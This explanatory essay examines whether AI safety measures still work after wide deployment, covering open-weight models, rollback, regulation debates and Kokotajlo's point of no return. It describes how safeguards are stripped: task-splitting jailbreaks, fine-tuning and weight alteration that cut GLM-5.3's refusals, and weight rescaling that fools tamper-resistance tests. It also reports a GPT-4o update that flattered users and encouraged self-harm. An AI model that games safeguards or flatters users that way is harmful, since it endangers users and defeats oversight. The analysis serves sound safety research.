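# Whether Safety Interventions Still Work Once AI Systems Are Widely Deployed

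## Forms of deployment and kinds of safety intervention

A safety intervention is any step people take to reduce the harm an AI system may cause. The term covers a developer's choices in training a model, filters that stop a chatbot from answering some requests, the decision to take a product off the market, and laws. It also covers defences that have little to do with AI, such as checks on who may order synthetic DNA. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much these interventions can still achieve once AI systems are widely used. Some think most of them come too late by then, because nobody can recall the copies and too many people depend on the systems. Others think developers can reverse much of what they release, and learn what to fix by releasing it.

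"Deployment" covers very different situations. It can mean a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers or a model file that thousands of strangers have copied. A safety measure that works well on the chatbot may have no effect on the copied models.

AI is already widely used. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, over 100 million of them paying (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). That count may be too high, because a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). Microsoft's broader estimate, which covers many companies' tools, is that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first (Goron, *Ireland rises to third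 globally for AI adoption*).

### Models, weights and forms of deployment

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. The developer's software sets the weights during training by feeding the network an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong. The trained model is effectively a very large file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison.

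A model such as GPT-5 is one component of a product such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A developer can build them into the model, by training it to refuse certain requests, or into the surrounding system, by adding a filter. Someone who copies the model's weights gets the refusal training but not the filter.

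A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls. Users reach it through an app, or through a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. The developer sees the traffic, can change the model for everyone at once, and can block any user.

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. Download sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which keeps many casual seekers from getting it but does not affect copies people have already saved.

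AI also reaches people inside other organisations' products and work. A shop's customer-service assistant may run on a model from a company that the shopper has never heard of. CTV News reported that when OpenAI passed a billion active users earlier in 2026, it said its models also reached more than two million businesses. The model may be hosted or open-weight, so this form of deployment overlaps with the other two. It adds a second organisation, with its own controls and its own reasons to keep the service running. AI use is also harder to count in this form. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), Microsoft's measure covers selected AI websites and apps but leaves out AI features inside office software and company systems.

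### Three meanings of "wide"

People call a deployment wide when it has very many users, when many independent parties hold the weights, or when users rely on it so heavily that giving it up would be difficult. These conditions often, but not always, occur together.

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but only OpenAI and any partners it trusts to run it have copies of the model's weights.

Suppose a university adapts an open-weight model to a language with few speakers, and 3,000 people download it. Its audience is tiny next to ChatGPT's, but each of those people controls their own copy. If the model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the university can only ask them to delete it.

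Deep reliance can arise even when a model has few users and a single holder. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on what developers can do when a model proves dangerous after release, describes a scenario in which a developer cuts back access to a misused model. The developer spares customers such as emergency services and energy firms, because suddenly losing service could itself be dangerous for them. Such customers may account for few users; an ambulance dispatch centre, for example, might have only forty staff at their desks.

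Reliance on a model also takes time to build. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its scientific language model Galactica after three days, before other products could come to depend on either. They expect withdrawal to get harder as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive tasks. A claim that wide deployment defeats safety measures is therefore hard to test until its author specifies what kind of wide deployment it covers.

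### Where interventions act

Interventions differ in the point at which they act, who can apply them, and whether they require the developer to keep control of the model.

| Where it acts | Examples | Who can apply it | Does it need the developer to keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Removing dangerous material from the training data; training the model to refuse harmful requests | The developer, and anyone who trains an open-weight model further | Not to work at first, but other holders of the weights can undo it |
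| Release decision | Testing before release; giving access to selected users first; keeping the weights private | The developer, or a regulator with power over releases | Yes, and publishing the weights ends that control |
| Access and monitoring | Blocking users, capping requests, filtering answers, watching for misuse | Whoever runs the model, including firms that build it into products | Yes, if the measure is to cover every user |
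| Rollback and withdrawal | Returning to an earlier version; ending access | The developer, sometimes on a government's order | Yes |
| Defences in society | Screening DNA orders; keeping offline backups; stronger log-ins | Suppliers, firms, hospitals, public agencies | No |
| Law | Duties to test models and report incidents; penalties for misuse | Legislatures, regulators, courts | It depends on what the law requires |

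Companies can base release decisions on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stricter safety requirements. For example, a company might commit in advance to adding tighter security and real-time monitoring if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that many of these frameworks included such commitments. The commitments remain largely voluntary.

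Developers can restrict a hosted model in many ways without switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues describe blocking particular users or admitting only approved ones, limiting how many requests a user can send, removing features such as web browsing, and forbidding high-stakes applications. Developers can combine these measures. For example, they might give outside auditors full access to a model and everyone else a narrower version. O'Brien and colleagues add that these measures are mostly unenforceable for open-weight models. Models inside other firms' products fall between these two cases, because the developer knows which firm holds the account but may know little about the people who use that firm's app.

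Rollback replaces the deployed version of a model with an earlier one, and withdrawal ends all access to the model, as developers did with some models in 2025 and 2026. Rollback depends on the earlier version being safe. O'Brien and colleagues note that if this is in doubt, a developer may have to withdraw the older versions too.

Defences in society do not depend on which model a person used. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop a dangerous order whether the customer got the sequence from a hosted chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on how well most such measures work against harms from AI, though some, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature.

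Law mostly works through the other interventions. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets requirements for transparency and safety, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires openness about safety frameworks and incidents. Both apply to companies that regulators can identify and fine. A law can also require a developer to withdraw a model, which the developer can do if the model is hosted but cannot fully do if its weights are open, whatever the penalty.

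### Measuring what an intervention achieves

An intervention is effective to the extent that it reduces harm compared with doing nothing, so it can be effective without preventing all harm. Users can sometimes get around the safeguards on current models by splitting a dangerous task into innocent-looking pieces and asking for help with each in a separate conversation. The existence of this workaround does not show how much harm the safeguards prevent.

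A simple piece of accounting helps here. It is an aid devised for the present discussion, not a formula from the research literature:

share of harm avoided = reach × strength

Reach is the share of the relevant harmful use that the intervention applies to. Strength is the share of harm it prevents where it applies. Both run from 0 to 1.

Suppose 1,000 equally harmful incidents would occur without intervention. A safeguard covers the models behind 900 of them, so its reach is 0.9, and it prevents 80% of the harm there, so its strength is 0.8. It therefore prevents 720 incidents, or 72%. If half of the serious misusers it covered switch to an unguarded model that serves them just as well, its reach falls to 0.45 and it prevents 360 incidents, or 36%.

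Strength is unchanged in this example, so a developer who tested the safeguard on its own model would measure 80% both before and after the switch, and could easily miss that the benefit had halved. The number of users would not reveal the loss either, because reach is a share of harmful use. A safeguard on a chatbot with a billion users has little reach against a particular crime if the few people planning it use something else.

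How much an intervention's reach falls depends on the harm. People who want help with an attack have a reason to look for an unguarded model. But a fix that stops a hosted model from accidentally giving bad medical advice will keep protecting people for as long as they use that model, and they have no reason to look for an unguarded one.

The example also assumes that the unguarded model is just as capable. If it is less capable, misusers who switch to it do less harm, and multiplying reach by strength understates the safeguard's effect. Suppose those who switch cause half the harm they otherwise would. Of the 1,000 incidents, the 100 that were never within the safeguard's reach still happen, another 90 get past it, and 225 come from people who switched. That makes 415, so the safeguard avoids 58.5% of the harm, compared with the 36% that reach times strength gives.

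Other measures can make up part of a loss in reach. Bengio and colleagues describe this as defence in depth, meaning several independent layers, so that one can hold where another fails. In the harsher case above, 640 incidents get through. If a defence outside the model stops 40% of those, whichever model people used, 384 remain and the two measures together prevent about 62% of the harm. This assumes that the outside defence works as well against people who switched models as against everyone else, but those who switched may well be more skilled.

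If the share of harm an intervention prevents falls from 72% to 36%, the intervention is weaker but not futile. Whether preventing 36% is enough to justify the intervention is a separate question. An intervention is futile if it has no effect, either because it covers none of the relevant use, because it prevents no harm in the use it does cover, or because everyone it would have stopped moves to an equally good alternative. Evidence that some people get around a safeguard is evidence that it is weaker, but it would take much more to show that it is futile.

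An intervention is harmful if it leaves more harm than doing nothing would have. Reach times strength can't be negative, so any new harm must be counted separately. If a withdrawal avoids 36% of the original harm but causes new harm equal to 10% of it, the net benefit is 26%. If the new harm equals 50%, the withdrawal is harmful. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic damage, and that it could drive customers to competitors. They advise developers to arrange fallbacks for safety-critical customers in advance, such as a less capable model or human operators.

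## The argument that interventions come too late

Some writers think that wide deployment makes safety interventions futile, not merely weaker. Each of them defends only part of the case. Put together, the parts form this argument:

1. After wide deployment, many copies of AI models, and many of the people using them, are beyond the reach of any developer or government.
2. People, firms and states come to depend on AI, so those who could still act lose the will to.
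3. For the worst harms, one actor whom no measure covers, or one failure of a measure, is enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. Further intervention therefore changes nothing.

The claim about copies and the claim about dependence use "wide" in different senses, and a single model may fit only one. A defender can fairly answer that the argument concerns AI as a whole, where some models can no longer be controlled and reliance on others makes governments reluctant to restrict any of them. But an argument about AI as a whole can't show that a particular measure on a particular model will fail.

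### Whether early measures are futile too

Someone who accepts this argument should want strong measures before deployment, such as keeping weights private or not building a dangerous system at all. A separate claim is that early measures are futile too, because deployment is inevitable. Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable* rejects that claim but reports the usual case for it, which is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can, is too useful not to build, and that if one lab holds back, a less responsible one will go ahead. Early measures are urgent if only late ones fail, but if early ones would fail too, there is little left to do except prepare for the results.

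The history of regulation is evidence against the broadest version of the inevitability claim. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that American rules have slowed life-saving drugs, made housing too expensive and all but destroyed the country's nuclear power industry. These cases show that one country can impede a technology, sometimes by accident, but not that rival countries can do it together, and other countries kept building reactors.

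A worldwide ban is also only one of many possible early measures. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts three things as slowing down: reducing the general pace of progress, for instance by cutting funding; moving people and money from riskier projects to other work; and halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. The worry that someone else will build the technology anyway applies mainly to restraint by a single lab, which achieves little if its rivals carry on. It has less force against a rule that also binds the rivals, though someone has to get them to accept the rule.

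Some safety measures could still be useful even if nobody can stop AI. In *Nicht abschalten, aber es braucht endlich Kontrolle*, a comment in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Charisius accepts that AI can no longer be stopped and concludes that it therefore needs clear rules. August (2026) argues similarly in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that slowing the race may be impossible, but oversight need not depend on the industry's permission. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* does not accept that AI is unstoppable, and disputes the objection that the United States and China each fear falling behind too much to sustain a pause.

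### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The worry that societies gain control of a technology too late long predates today's AI. The best-known version comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early on, when people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996).

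Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time these effects were clear, change was hard because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Technologies develop together, so changing one means changing many others.

The dilemma supports less of the futility argument than people who cite it sometimes suppose. Collingridge did say that control often proves impossible, but he described control at the late stage as expensive and slow, and an expensive measure can still be worthwhile. Governments took lead out of petrol decades after cars had become common, which was too late for the people already harmed but still protected those born afterwards.

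Collingridge did not think the dilemma left people helpless. Since he expected prediction to fail, he advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does little damage before they fix it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 review of his work by Genus and Stirling, found that researchers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work. It lists several of his other remedies, including keeping a range of technical options open, preferring options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what correcting a mistake would cost, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. He also wanted people to keep monitoring technologies after they had become entrenched, which would make little sense if he had thought late control futile.

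Croy's main objection is that this advice requires the foresight that Collingridge says people lack. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. A developer told to take the most correctable path would not know which path that was, or how much money to give up for it. Croy answers that knowledge comes in degrees. People are rarely either completely ignorant or fully informed only when it is too late, and between those extremes they can make sure that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct.

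AI seems to be one of these intermediate cases. Developers already test models before release for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so they know more about the risks than the carmakers of 1908 did. But *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how the dilemma has worked out in practice, identifies types of risk that societies have found harder to manage. One of them involves "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which is a fair description of general-purpose AI.

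Shen's *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* argues that states make the dilemma worse through rivalry, because export controls, investment screening and similar measures adopted in the name of security keep countries from learning from each other's regulation. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) attributes the problem to incentives, since many actors hold different kinds of power over AI but may have little reason to use it for a common end. If that is right, intervening late is hard partly because these actors don't cooperate, which can change, and not only because they lack the means.

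Scholars who write about AI and the Collingridge dilemma mostly conclude that governments should act sooner. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses that Collingridge did not call the dilemma insurmountable, and that it arises from human decisions and institutions. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) accepts that later, better-informed interventions may no longer work, because harms can spread quickly through a complex system. It concludes that policymakers must be able to respond early and at scale. For a flaw in a widely used trading tool, for example, manual checks may not be enough, and automated oversight may be necessary despite its own risks.

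### Kokotajlo's point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people trying to reduce the risk of AI systems taking control from humans should plan around the day when they can no longer reduce that risk much. He called this the point of no return. It might come years before any AI holds power, just as an asteroid can become impossible to deflect long before it hits.

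Kokotajlo gave three examples of how it could happen:

- A lab has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Other groups will soon build their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve faster than safety techniques do, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them or keep them out of positions of power.
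- AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

Only the example of AI in the economy fits the claim that dependence removes the will to act. In the contained-agent example, the point of no return comes before the dangerous system is deployed. So wide deployment and the point of no return are different events, and either can come first. There may still be plenty of room to act after a model has gained a billion users.

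Kokotajlo allowed that influence might drain away over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. A commenter under *The date of AI Takeover* thought this concession should have been the main point. The commenter objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions, and gave the example of using a net to stop a falling 1 kg ball before it hits the ground. The ball speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second, so after *t* seconds its momentum is 9.8*t* kg·m/s. A net that can hold 49 kg·m/s will stop it during the first 5 seconds, and a net twice as strong will stop it during the first 10. Because the deadline depends on the net's strength, it would be a mistake to work out the deadline first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

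Kokotajlo agreed with the substance and replied that he had defined the point relative to a "we", meaning a person or group whose current influence could fall drastically. The commenter still doubted that anyone could identify such a moment in practice, and added that a pessimist should think most of the chances were lost long ago. Kokotajlo answered that he measured the loss from the influence people have today, so earlier missed chances do not count.

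Kokotajlo's concept is useful for planning, since a person choosing between a one-year project and a ten-year project needs some idea of when the opportunity to act will end. But saying only that it is "too late" for AI safety leaves out who is acting, by what means, and against which harm. A developer may be unable to recall a published model while DNA suppliers still have time to screen orders. Another commenter noted that people understand the problem better each year, so they may be able to do more later even as some options close.

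Loss of political will is an especially doubtful point of no return. A comment on *AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" version, reached when people could in theory turn powerful AI systems off but lack the geopolitical will to do it. The commenter objects that such will can disappear and come back. Copies of a published model, however, cannot be retrieved even if political will returns.

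### Commentators who expect regulation to fail

Much of the recent pessimism is about whether governments will act rather than whether action would work. The 2026 Financial Times column *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* argues from precedent. Eunice Newton Foote showed in 1856 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and British scientists showed in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer, yet emissions continued and smoking killed hundreds of millions of people. Rules for children's use of social media are only now arriving, two decades late. The columnist expects the same with AI because companies fight regulation, most voters think about AI only as consumers, and states no longer cooperate globally.

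These precedents are good evidence that regulation comes late, but they do little to show that late regulation achieves nothing. Societies that began to restrict smoking decades after the science was clear still prevented many deaths, because most of the harm was yet to come and each person who did not start smoking reduced it.

*Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), another Financial Times column reprinted in The Irish Times, argues that AI is dangerous and that governments should certainly try to regulate it, but that they will probably fail. One reason is that the race between companies and the race between the United States and China reinforce each other. An attempt that will probably fail can still be worth making if success would matter enough, and the column proposes a kind of disarmament treaty between the two countries. It describes growing public fear of disruption as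 an opening.

The former British diplomat Carne Ross, in *How Power Works*, argues that neither government regulation nor self-regulation can work. He says that AI is already spread across countless machines, that anyone can download and alter many of the models, and that countries and companies gain too much by competing. He also describes AI as a complex system whose many interacting parts keep changing, and says no central authority can control such a system. Ross contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which states managed to limit because only states had them.

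Ross applies this reasoning to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test the most advanced models before release, voluntarily at first. Ross doubts that every lab would take part. He also thinks AI is becoming efficient enough for small groups to do without huge data centres, and he notes that financial regulators, on whom the proposal is based, failed to prevent the 2008 crash. His doubt about voluntary testing is reasonable. But many of his points concern the people who hold copies of models, whereas testing before release applies to the companies that make them, and the cost of developing a leading model still keeps the number of those companies small.

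Ross starts from much the same premise as the complexity researchers, but where they conclude that governments need faster and larger-scale controls, he concludes that formal control is impossible. He proposes instead to "immunise" society by making it highly distributed, giving its members the knowledge and values to resist harm, and matching harmful AI with technical countermeasures. He calls this only a hypothesis, but it is a proposal for intervention after wide deployment, so he evidently thinks some measures could still help, even though he rejects rules imposed from above.

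In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Ben Rhodes (2026), who advised President Barack Obama on national security, calls this powerlessness an illusion. He describes a circle of excuses in which AI companies say that only the government can slow them, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both say that China makes stopping impossible. He lists rules that governments could adopt, including standard safety tests before release, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents, bans on some uses, and a requirement that systems stay under human control. If governments will not act, he wants the companies to agree on a pause or a marked slowdown. He concedes that nobody can undo the invention of AI and that his list would not solve every problem, but he does not see this as a reason not to try.

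This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can act, but a weaker one to the claim that acting would not help, because Rhodes does not estimate how much harm any of his rules would prevent or say what they would do about models that people have already downloaded. In *Behind the Curtain*, Jim VandeHei (2026) is more specific about the powers needed. He calls for a body that could review models and shut them down if they behave dangerously, and reports that most major labs would accept one if it also bound their rivals. Like the pessimists, he sees a deadline, but he insists that it has not passed. He warns that the chances of the worst outcomes will soar, probably early in 2027, if leaders keep hesitating.

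### Whether one failure is enough

The claim that a single failure suffices has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that *n* people or groups hold a dangerous model, and that each has the same small probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with it over a year. Suppose also that their actions are independent, so that what one does tells us nothing about what the others will do. The chance that a given holder causes no catastrophe is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

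P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* = 0.001, an invented figure, halving the number of holders has these effects:

| Number of holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Average wait for the first one | Expected number of incidents in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, cut to 50 | 9.5%, falling to 4.9% | 10 years, rising to 20 | 0.1, falling to 0.05 |
| 1,000, cut to 500 | 63%, falling to 39% | 1 year, rising to 2 | 1, falling to 0.5 |
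| 10,000, cut to 5,000 | 99.995%, falling to 99.3% | 5 weeks, rising to 10 | 10, falling to 5 |

The futility argument has some force when there are many holders. With 10,000, removing half of them barely changes the risk for the year, and lowering that risk to 50% would require removing about 93% of them. With 1,000 holders, removing half lowers the risk by 24 percentage points. One failure can be enough for catastrophe in both cases, so that premise alone does not make a measure futile. The argument also requires the assumption that there are so many dangerous holders that at least one is almost certain to succeed.

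The assumption of identical, independent holders leaves out important differences between real ones. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 holders would never cause a catastrophe and that each of the other ten has a 10% chance of doing so. The average chance per holder is still 0.001, and the overall risk is 65%. A measure that stops eight of those ten cuts the risk to 19%, although 992 people still have the model. Making 500 law-abiding holders delete their copies leaves the risk at 65%. Relying on voluntary compliance may therefore do little to reduce the risk, because the people who comply are probably not the dangerous ones.

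Each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe also depends on circumstances that all holders share. The model may not be good enough to make the catastrophe possible. If there is an even chance of that, the total risk can't exceed 50% however many people hold a copy. If one holder finds a method that works and publishes it, *p* rises for everyone. Defences outside the model can also lower *p* for everyone. If such a defence cut *p* to a hundredth of what it was, the risk from 10,000 holders would fall from 99.995% to 9.5%, even if no copies were recalled.

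The yearly figures also understate the value of delay. Halving the number of holders doubles the average wait for the first catastrophe, whether there are 100 holders or 10,000. A few extra weeks may be worth little, but extra years can be worth a lot if people use them. For example, there might again be 1,000 holders, with a defence that removes 90% of the risk ready after one year. If the model spreads at once, the chance of catastrophe over two years is about 67%. If restrictions keep it from spreading until the defence is in place, the chance is about 9.5%. This assumes that the defence arrives on time and that the restrictions hold for the whole first year.

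Even in the worst row of the table, the halving avoids a catastrophe in about one of every 150 such cases. People who think that one catastrophe could end civilisation, leaving no chance to learn from it, have more reason than most to care about odds like that. They may still prefer to work on something else, such as outside defences.

Most harms from AI come from many separate incidents rather than a single catastrophe. The total damage from fraud, fake intimate images and bad medical advice depends on how many incidents occur, because the fiftieth hurts its victim as much as the first. For harms like these, the last column of the table is the relevant one. With 10,000 holders, halving the number of holders prevents five of the ten expected incidents, even though at least one is still almost certain to happen.

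## Downloadable models that cannot be recalled

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, many thousands of people can obtain copies, and nobody can reliably recall those copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. When an update to the hosted model GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, as calling the result of such releases "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

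Only the spread of copies is irreversible, though. People can still change how much harm the copies do.

### From publication to redistribution

Once people have saved copies of a model, the developer can no longer withdraw it, since they can keep using their copies and pass them on. Governments can still ban the model, and a ban will bind companies that want to sell products built on it. But it will do little about copies on private disks, and nothing about copies in countries that have not adopted it. Licence terms are even weaker than bans. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

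When people run the model on their own machines, the developer can no longer filter answers, spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident to a user. But some models need an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable level, including GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Many people who want to use such a model must therefore rent machines or pay a hosting company, and those companies can watch for misuse and cut customers off. This safeguard does not cover small models, and it weakens as computing gets cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

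Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further, which can remove its safeguards, sometimes by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, note that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may not notice the change unless it repeats the safety tests. If the developer publishes a corrected model, many users affected by an accidental flaw will install it because they want a model that works properly, but someone who removed the safeguards on purpose has no reason to.

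Someone who removes a model's safeguards can share the modified version with people who could not have made it themselves. The difficulty of removing safeguards is therefore a poor guide to how many people will end up with a model that has none. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Laws against making and sharing such material still apply, and download sites can refuse to carry the models, but the original developer cannot control the modified copies, even if it trained its own model to refuse such requests.

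### Measurements of missing and removed safeguards

In the conference talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of published models with deliberately removed safeguards at about 7,000. He searched Hugging Face for two words that people commonly use to label such models, so the figure omits models with other labels or on other sites. It also counts every upload equally, so a weak model that nobody uses adds as much to the total as a strong, popular one. The count shows that modified models are easy to find, but it is weak evidence of how much harm they do.

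Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The nonprofit SaferAI tested it on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's hosted model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

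The models SaferAI compared differ in developer as well as in form of release. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more, and it seems to have done so with the next model, GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.3, as released, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. After Anthropic's researchers altered the weights, it refused only 6% of the time, and a smaller version refused 14% of the time. The altered model could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. GLM-5.2 therefore lacked refusals because of Z.ai's own choice, whereas GLM-5.3 was trained to refuse but lost most of its refusals once someone else controlled the weights.

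Even without such changes, the refusals were not very robust. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so the company has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But GLM-5.3's weights are public, so others can check the result by repeating the test.

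Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of technology, published pilot results from a broader benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Each was a single question with no follow-up, worded with a harmful purpose, a neutral one or a benign one such as research. The testers judged whether an answer gave real help by comparing it with the results of equivalent web searches.

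About a third of the responses gave real help. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they opened with a warning or refusal and then answered. They complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful aim and 42% of those that claimed to be research, although the technical content was the same.

Open-weight models were not always more willing to help in the benchmark. The two safest models were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese company MiniMax's model came close behind. The clearest difference was between intact and modified models. Two published models whose safety training had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are too few to show what is typical, but the result agrees with Anthropic's. Falcon3's good score therefore applies only when people use the model as its developer released it. Its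 refusals may be strong but, in the terms used earlier, still have little reach among people planning an attack.

The pilot probably understates what a persistent user could get, since nobody tried again after a refusal. However, it measured only answers, and a user who got an answer that goes beyond a web search would still have more to do before carrying out an attack.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

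Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Researchers have tried to make this training harder to undo, with limited success. Casper says the best such defences usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile training, or a couple of hundred at most, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more laborious.

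Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it in the first place. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien (not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*) and colleagues. The researchers removed text related to biological hazards, trained models on the rest, and then tried to teach those models the missing subject. Casper, who worked on the study, says that the filtered models resisted this about ten times as well as models protected by previous methods, which were applied after training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

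Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works best when it removes the technical knowledge of a whole field, and less well for a narrow scientific topic or for a tendency such as rudeness, which a model can pick up again from a few examples. Nobody yet knows whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. This gap is serious because hacking is the ability that most worries those who have tested GLM-5.3.

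Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the *Deep Ignorance* result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the filtered models resisted retraining because of how their weights happened to represent what they had learned (the parameterisation), not because the dangerous information was missing.

A toy model shows how this could be. Let its output be the product of two weights, *a* and *b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 the output is 1, and with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.25 it is also 1, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by looking at the output. Now someone trains each version to output 2. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, and the effect of *a* depends on the size of *b*, and the other way round. With a step size of 0.05 and an error of 1, one step adds 0.05*b* to *a* and 0.05*a* to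 *b*:

- first version: 1.05 × 1.05 ≈ 1.10
- second version: 4.0125 × 0.45 ≈ 1.81

The second version has nearly reached the target after one step, though it started with no more information than the first.

Rosati and colleagues rescaled the *Deep Ignorance* models on the same principle, without changing the models' answers. They then trained filtered and unfiltered models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on questions about hazardous biology, with three runs of 293 steps per model. The table gives average final accuracy on the training questions and on new ones, and the median number of steps before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

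| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling the filtered model removed its disadvantage on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it look more tamper-resistant than the filtered one, although it had learned from all the dangerous text. A tamper-resistance test that uses only the weights as released can therefore rank models incorrectly, because an attacker can rescale the weights first.

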